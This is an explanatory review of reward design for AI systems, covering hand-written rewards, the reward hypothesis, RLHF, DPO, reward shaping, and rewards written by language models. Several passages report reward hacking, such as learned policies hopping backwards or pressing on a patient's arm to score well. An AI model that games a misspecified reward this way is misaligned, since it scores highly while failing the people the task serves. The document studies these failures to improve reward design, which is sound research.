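# Reward design for AI systems: from hand-written objectives to learned preferences and several stakeholders

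## What a reward is and how it came to be learned

Reward design is deciding what counts as doing well for an AI system. This is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to what the system does, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. For a long time, engineers mostly wrote these rules themselves. A newer practice, now common for language models, is to learn the rule from people's judgments of what the system produces. This raises the question of whose judgments to use, which was easier to overlook when the rules were written by hand.

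### Policy, reward and return

Take a self-driving car. At each moment the car is in some state (its position, its speed, whatever the sensors pick up), and its software chooses an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The policy is the whole of that behaviour: for every state, the probabilities of the possible actions. After each step the reward function produces a number, and the sum of those numbers over a trip is the return. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a trip through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with actions a₁, a₂ and so on, has the return

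G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Traffic involves chance, so designers compare policies by expected return, the average over all the trips that a policy might produce. Training is roughly a loop: run the policy, estimate its return, shift it towards actions that did better, and run it again. (Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The example below leaves it out.)

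Suppose the designers award 1 point per kilometre of progress, subtract half a point for each jolt a passenger would feel, and subtract 50 for a crash. A smooth ten-kilometre trip returns 10, and the same trip with four jolts returns 8. A trip that ends in a crash halfway returns 5 − 50 = −45. A car that never leaves its parking space returns 0. Although this ranking looks sensible, training on this reward would favour a car that drives smoothly but crashes halfway on one trip in ten over one that stays parked, because its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−45) = 4.5. No regulator would license such a car. The weights make this crash rate acceptable, even though nobody wrote that down. The reward also ignores fuel, traffic law, pollution and the stress on nearby cyclists, all of which Knox and colleagues list as things a driving reward might have to cover.

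### The reward hypothesis

Squeezing all of this into one number is a strong restriction, and the usual licence for it is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the system receives. This is an assumption, and researchers know fairly exactly when it is true. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a goal to be a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

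- **Completeness.** Any two prospects can be ranked, if only as a tie.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking never runs in a circle.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses their order.
- **Continuity.** For a best, a middling and a worst prospect, some gamble between best and worst is exactly as good as the middling one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two histories can only scale the strength of the preference between them, by a factor that depends on that experience alone.

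The first four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new.

Ordinary-sounding goals can break these conditions. One example is "Arrive as fast as possible, provided expected harm stays below a limit." Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a hard limit of this kind can violate both independence and continuity, because mixing in a harmless option may bring a forbidden prospect back under the limit and flip the ranking. A goal that requires consistency across situations can also break them. Suppose a car may keep left on both of two roads, or right on both, but must not switch. Left-left and right-right would each have to earn more total reward than left-right and right-left. But because rewards add up across the roads, the two acceptable totals sum to exactly what the two unacceptable ones do, so no assignment of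 rewards can meet this requirement. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the general result: in any finite environment of the standard type, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the current state can express. A designer can fix the two-road case by letting the state record which side the car took on the first road, but this makes the state more complicated, and the designer has to know in advance that the record is needed.

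Skalse and Abate go further in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, proving that no single reward of the usual kind can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues similarly from biology that an animal's drives can be combined into one score unless they work as minimum requirements. The two sides' mathematical results are compatible, but they still dispute whether a goal that doesn't meet the five conditions is a real goal or a confused one. Bowling and colleagues explicitly presume that goals can be rationally expressed, which is easier to grant for one person with one purpose than for a group.

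Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies the same. It is therefore natural to ask people for their preferences and infer the rewards from them.

### From comparisons to scores

The commonest way to ask is a pairwise comparison, a judgment that one of two responses is better. Turning a pile of such judgments into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If u(y) is the utility of response y to the person judging, the chance that the person prefers y to a rival y′ is

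P(y preferred to y′) = σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Choice sharpness, η, measures how reliably someone's comparisons follow their own utilities. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high η they almost always choose the response with the higher utility. When the scaled gap η(u(y) − u(y′)) equals 1, the probability of choosing y is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A scaled gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning.

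The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change them. Comparisons alone can't separate η from u, because halving all the utilities and doubling η leaves each probability the same. Real data can also contradict the model, which predicts that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A beats C 88% of the time, because the differences in utility add.

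### A short history

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of weighing outcomes by value and probability from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to mid-twentieth-century control theory. Control engineers had a comparatively easy task because success for a circuit or a motor has a clear definition, such as minimum energy use. Researchers later applied the optimisation methods developed for such problems to language models, where success has no such definition.

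The classic statement of learning a reward instead of writing it is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It reverses the usual problem by starting with behaviour that is already good and finding the reward it maximises. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates the idea with a car whose reward weights come from recordings of human drivers. A reward can carry over to new situations, unlike a record of somebody's steering. The paper's central difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives, and they acknowledged that this was a heuristic.

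Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. Few people can show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move, though most could tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgments to train AI systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network fitted a reward to their answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with an allowance for one answer in ten being random, while the policy trained on the latest version of that reward. The method learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. It also used about an hour of judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for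 which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward.

The same approach, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later produced language models that followed instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the results. Annotators preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. This mattered a great deal commercially, because a small amount of human judgment had improved the model for users more than a hundredfold increase in size.

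A year later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model was optional. RLHF maximises reward minus a drift penalty, whose weight is λ, for straying from the starting model. The best policy for that objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

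where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting one. Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters this worked at least as well as the longer procedure. The reward is still there, in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Any objection to compressing people's judgments into one score therefore applies to this method too.

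### Three claims in one slogan

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of reward design as a move from explicit specification to learned evaluation. People who argue for this move tend to treat three independent claims as one.

The argument for learning objectives rather than writing them is that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, an asymmetry that Christiano and colleagues exploited. The two approaches can be combined, however. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) has people work out measurable outcomes from the task's objectives, uses an algorithm to select which outcomes become terms of the reward, and uses preference queries only to fit the weights.

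*Objectives should be revised over time.* Classical reinforcement learning assumes that the same state and action always earn the same reward. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that human preferences drift with experience and may shift even during a long labelling session. Deployed systems also change their surroundings. AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) gives the example of a smart thermostat. As it adapts, the occupants dress differently and other appliances draw more power, but the reward accounts for neither effect. However, Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting a reward merely until a particular learning algorithm behaves well. They would change it only when the designers' understanding of the task has changed.

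*Objectives should reflect the preferences of many people rather than one designer.* For a car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among the stakeholders, and the weight given to each may differ by region. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own method fell short of this. Their model reflected the preferences of a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They thought it impossible to train one system that matched everyone's preferences.

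Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reward learned from forty contractors and then left unchanged fits only the claim about learning. A traffic reward that a city wrote by hand, put to a public vote and amended every year would fit the other two.

### Why a learned reward is a collective decision

Learning a reward from many people's preferences is partly a problem of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, as in an election. This may not be obvious, because reward learning can look at first like measurement, with annotators' answers as noisy readings of a quality that each response has.

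Suppose 73% of comparisons favour response y over y′. Everyone may have the same utilities, with a scaled gap of 1 between the responses, and choose the wrong one by mistake 27% of the time. Or 73% of people may firmly want y and the other 27% just as firmly want y′. With one judgment per person, the two cases produce similar data and the same fitted reward. In the first case the score estimates a preference everyone shares, while in the second it decides whose preference prevails, using a rule nobody voted on. Ouyang and colleagues could not easily tell these cases apart because, to save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. They did measure agreement between annotators, which was about 73% (it matches the figure in the example by coincidence).

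Pooled judgments can even form a pattern that no set of scores fits. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Scores cannot reproduce such a cycle, so some error remains however good the model is and however much data it has, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains. Social choice theorists have long studied these cycles, along with deeper obstacles to pooling preferences such as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

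Their results do not transfer directly to AI. Voters in an election can consider every candidate on a short list, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, and a few annotators compare only a few pairs of them. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate to prompts, responses and people outside the data. Halpern and colleagues add a complication that has no close parallel in elections. Users interact only with the policy trained on the reward, and that policy may fail to combine judgments fairly even if the reward does.

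## Writing a reward by hand and checking it

To write a reward by hand, a designer lists the outcomes that matter, finds a way to measure each one and gives each a weight. Researchers have studied this practice most closely in cars and robots, though language models have their own version in automatic tests and marking rubrics. There is no agreed method. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, says that best practices don't exist yet and sketches a procedure that might become one:

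1. Find the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, and a per-step measure of each that adds up to the right total over a whole trip.
2. Combine the measures in a formula with adjustable weights, preferably a plain weighted sum.
3. Adjust the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the designer does.
4. Evaluate the result, and go back whenever it exposes a mistake.

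Most teams follow a looser process than Knox's, in which they guess at a reward, train a policy, watch it, change the weights and train again until they like what they see. The behaviour of one particular learning algorithm then determines the weights, whereas Knox's procedure derives them from the designer's own preferences.

### Measuring and weighting outcomes

Knox and colleagues found three outcomes of a drive hard to define. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route completed, but it gives a car that always stops exactly halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. The researchers would much rather use the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or imprisonment, which have no common unit. A driver who brakes late but safely may frighten passengers, and it isn't clear whether to measure that with surveys or by seeing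 who rides again.

The weights have to make these unlike things comparable. Knox and colleagues suggest valuing everything in money, as governments already do for some outcomes. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Published driving rewards tend to be less principled. One that Knox and colleagues reproduce gives up to 1 point per time step for speed, with the maximum at 80 km/h, and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset a collision.

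The discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, can make even well-chosen weights ineffective. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash one minute ahead counts for about 0.25% of its stated penalty. For tasks that end, such as a drive, Knox recommends defining the return without discounting, even if the learning algorithm uses it.

### Reward shaping

Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives matches this aim exactly, because the return is then minus the time taken. But a robot that starts by moving at random may take a long time to find the goal and learn from reaching it. A designer might try to speed up learning by giving +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The best policy is then to step back and forth forever, because the robot gets no more reward once it reaches the goal.

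Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues dislike the usual names for it because the names suggest the system is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a bad formula.

Paying for behaviour that designers think will help, on top of the outcomes they want, is called reward shaping. One form of it is safe. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each state is, and pays for changes in it:

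R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, so in an endless run, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, they sum to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so the best policy stays the best. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that, in endless runs, every such Φ preserves the whole ranking of behaviours if and only if the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states. On the grid, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring discounting, a step towards the goal then earns an extra 1 and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing extra.

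Driving researchers have mostly shaped rewards without this protection. Some rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These are decent habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers with shaped driving rewards in detail. None separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox advises keeping shaping in its own function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return climbs while the true one stalls or falls, the policy is collecting shaping rewards without getting better at the true objective.

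### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these papers closely, largely by corresponding with their authors. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward itself has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result or example from driving |
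|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payment for how to act instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward |
| Wrong preferences | People agree that one trip is better, and the reward ranks it lower | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward accepts gambles that people would refuse | All 9 rewards failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies repeat bad behaviour that the reward pays for | No catastrophic cases; one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
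| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | Leaving out passenger comfort permits violent braking |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | A crash penalty and a repair bill both charge for the damaged car |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until training goes well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task definition | 9 of 10 papers |

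Checking a reward's risk tolerance takes only arithmetic. Muslimani and colleagues use an example in which a completed drive returns +10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. As in the earlier driving example, the order of the outcomes looks right, but a car that crashes on one drive in ten still beats a parked one, with an expected return of +4. If the chance of a crash is q, the expected return is 10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q, which is zero at q = 1/6. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six. If drives are ten kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 kilometres.

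Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on nine published rewards and compared the results with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. Their figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, the teenage crash rate multiplied by 37, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All nine came from research projects, so the result isn't direct evidence about the cars that companies have put on the road.

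Small penalties have a practical use in training. If the crash penalty is large, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The true value may be very large. In the example above, accepting no more than one crash in 10,000 drives requires a crash to have a return of about −100,000. Some training software also clips rewards to a narrow range, which would discard most of such a penalty without warning.

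### What trial and error does to experts

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward this way. The task involved a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

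A reward of 1 when the creature isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. For 53% of the final rewards, the best policy didn't do the task properly when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The usual cause was that people rated each situation separately and forgot that rewards accumulate, as 83% did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a reasonable ranking of situations, but the best policy under it is to keep drinking and never eat. A creature that stays at the water collects 0.3 on nearly every step, while one that walks to the food risks getting thirsty on the way and receiving −1 for each step until it drinks again.

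Many participants also overfitted by tuning the reward to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In the worst reported example, the discarded reward scored about 138,000 and the chosen one about 1,000 under the same algorithm.

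Computer experiments on the same task suggest that this is easy to do. Booth and colleagues trained policies on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the creature did. They then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A designer who keeps adjusting until the policy behaves may therefore learn little about whether the reward is right. Booth and colleagues studied a single toy task, so their percentages may not generalise far, but it is worrying that experts struggled even when they had only four numbers to choose and knew the aim.

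*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective, given the environment the designer had in mind, instead of taking it literally. The system then plans cautiously in new environments. This approach fits the finding that many participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

A designer can also test a reward on recorded behaviour before training anything. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this in their 2025 paper. A person compares pairs of recorded runs, or gambles between runs. The designer then computes which of each pair has the higher return, and the coefficient measures agreement:

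σ_TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the driving example, most people would rank a completed drive first, then staying parked, then the drive with a 10% crash risk, then the certain crash. The reward swaps the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the formula counts every pair equally, the coefficient can be fairly high even when the reward gets the most important pair wrong. Here, the reward favors sending out a car that crashes on one drive in ten over leaving it parked.

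In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two ready-made rewards. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a more realistic test. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, the preferences of a "domain expert" (one of the researchers), and the return each clip received under the participant's current weights. Six of them also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

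Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. In the group without the coefficient, which had five people, a mean of 20% with the reported standard error of 20 points is possible only if the policy trained on one person's reward landed almost every time and the other four almost never did.

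The coefficient didn't save much labour either. People revised their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's own hand-written reward landed the craft every time, so the eight terms were sufficient and the hard part was finding the weights. When Muslimani and colleagues had a computer fit the weights to 148 of the expert's comparisons, using a smoothed version of the coefficient, the success rate was 70%. That was about as good as people did with the coefficient, and it took no tuning by hand.

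### Rewards written by language models

Another way to save labour is to have a language model propose the rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as code. The system trained policies on the candidates that ran, scored the policies and kept the best reward. It then sent that reward back to GPT-4 with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions. Some revisions changed a weight, while others replaced a formula or added a term. Each run had five rounds, and each task had five runs.

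Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts were active researchers who had designed the tasks, but the comparison used only one human reward per task, while Eureka searched through up to 400 candidates. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen when trained in stages with Eureka's rewards. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a system that people can steer with comments produced rewards that matched or beat expert-written code on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

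Eureka also depends on a measure of success that people had already written. It needs to score each trained policy to choose among candidate rewards, and the benchmarks supplied that score. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, the score was whether the policy had succeeded. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping but not the definition of success. Its search is also large-scale trial and error, so the risk of overfitting to one algorithm remains.

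By 2026 there were many such systems, and their differing test conditions made them hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduced a benchmark called BIRD that rebuilds 14 methods in shared code. The team compared six of them on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Most performed about equally well. The team also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

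- showing the model its last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- judging candidates by task success
- keeping the training snapshot that scored highest on the candidate's own reward.

Revising the rewards had a limited effect. With a budget of 16 candidate rewards, Eureka did about as well on seven of ten manipulation tasks when it generated all 16 at once as when it spread them over several rounds. Feedback between rounds did help on three of the harder tasks.

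Two authors then watched recordings of the robots and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable scores, which means the fault lay in the benchmark's reward. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

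Two raters, both authors, are a weak basis for claims about what people in general find natural. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.54 for naturalness, against 0.83 for completion. The humanoid results are clearer, because 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible score for naturalness, and the raters were highly confident in every one. A larger panel would be very unlikely to count hopping backwards as walking.

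### Does this end manual reward design?

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, particularly where several AI systems must work together. They think that turning a purpose into numbers loses too much. The instruction "collaborate efficiently" covers sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from failure, most of which a weighted sum leaves out. It also applies equally to two robots or twenty. A language model can revise a reward soon after it goes wrong, whereas an engineer may need days or weeks. People who couldn't judge a list of weights can also read an objective written in words and challenge it.

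They are probably right about the tuning. Eureka supports them, and BIRD provides stronger evidence, because one of the team's methods outranked every earlier method except one without access to the benchmark's score. It relied instead on a model that judged images of the robot against the task description. This answers part of the complaint that automated design needs a ready-made measure of success.

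There is less evidence for the larger claim. Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited, and they propose experiments to test their thesis. They cite a system called CARD as having removed people from the revision loop. According to the BIRD team, CARD checks whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, which requires an existing definition of success. Su and colleagues also concede that plain language is ambiguous. "Agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and different models might turn it into quite different rewards.

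BIRD's humanoids show a related problem. The instruction "walk" specifies a goal but almost nothing about how to achieve it, and maximising a benchmark score doesn't require the language model writing the reward to specify the rest. Having another model watch the result helps only when the important facts are visible. People's ratings of task completion from video correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Contact force can't be seen in a recording, and speed is hard to judge when the gait is strange. The AI judge also scored clips that didn't show whether the task had succeeded. The researchers discovered this by watching the clips themselves, and they also found that some of the task descriptions were wrong.

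## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what is still written by hand

The raters who watched the humanoids hopping backwards could tell that something was wrong, although no term in the reward covered it. Learning a reward from comparisons uses that ability, but it requires enough human judgments to train a model to predict what people would prefer.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good responses. It then takes four steps:

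1. For each prompt x, the model generates two or more responses.
2. An annotator compares two of them and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻.
3. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices. It is often a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of text.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

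To fit the reward model, training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The term inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the annotator made, with η set to 1. If the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the average therefore finds the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. (When annotators disagree, the same loss also decides between them, by a rule close to a classical voting method.)

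The last step maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy more often gives responses that the starting model rarely gave. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy may end up giving only a few high-scoring responses.

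The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses and one scores a point higher. At λ = 1, the better one is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other after training, so the policy gives it 73% of the time. At λ = 0.2 the ratio is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the share rises to 99.3%.

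The formula magnifies mistakes in the same way. If the two responses are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 0.2 points, the overrated one appears 55% of the time at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 0.2. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators disagree, a small distortion in the scores can likewise become a large one in the policy.

### Skipping the separate reward model

Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF gets near the best policy by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting. Direct preference optimisation avoids the sum by fitting the policy straight to the comparisons. Its loss has the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores:

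loss = −log σ(λ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − λ log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))).

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce nonsense. They also prove that the shortcut can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry model allows, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

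### Other evidence about what people want

Comparisons are convenient for text, but people reveal their preferences in other ways too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option c corresponds to some behaviour of the system, ψ(c), and the chance that a person picks it is

P(c) = exp(η r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(η r(ψ(c′))) over all the options c′.

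With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have done the task. This eases a problem Ng and Russell described in 2000, that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Under a zero reward, every option is equally likely, so a reward that makes the demonstrated option more likely than the others explains the demonstration better.

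Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, since the person could have let it continue. The choice implies that they prefer the robot stopping where it is to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, when someone pushes a robot arm away from a cup, they presumably prefer the corrected path to the original one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction as evidence about the moments leading up to it. However, the designer has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

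Even a hand-written reward can serve as evidence in this way. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that a designer is likely to write a particular draft if it produces good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of:

P(draft | true reward) ∝ exp(η × expected true return of the behaviour that the draft produces there).

The paper's example is a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt paths and writes a draft reward with no penalty for lava. Without lava present, a reward that penalises it produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the draft is equally good evidence for both. A robot that takes this into account and plans for bad cases will go around lava, while one that takes the draft literally may drive straight through it. The drawback is that the first robot would be just as cautious around a harmless new surface, such as gravel, until someone gave it more evidence.

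*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. For each type, a formula gives the probability of the feedback under a candidate reward. Multiplying the probabilities shows how well that reward explains all the evidence, and no one has to decide by hand how much weight to give a rating relative to a demonstration. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, the combination scored between 93.5 and 100 on six simulated tasks. Demonstrations alone were less reliable, scoring from 46.5 on a grid task to 115.7 on Lunar Lander.

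Part of this advantage came from having more feedback in total. When the total was held equal, a single well-chosen type often beat a mixture on the grid tasks, but mixtures matched or beat the best single type on the harder control tasks. On two grid tasks, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, but at most half when the demonstrations were unreliable. All of the feedback was simulated. There is less evidence from people, but *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) includes a study in which participants rated robot behaviour. Its method did consistently better than an earlier rating-based one, although participants varied widely.

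### Over-optimisation

A reward model estimates how good a response is, and training favours responses that score highly on that estimate. Some of these responses are good, and others are overrated. With stronger optimisation, the overrated ones can become more common, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

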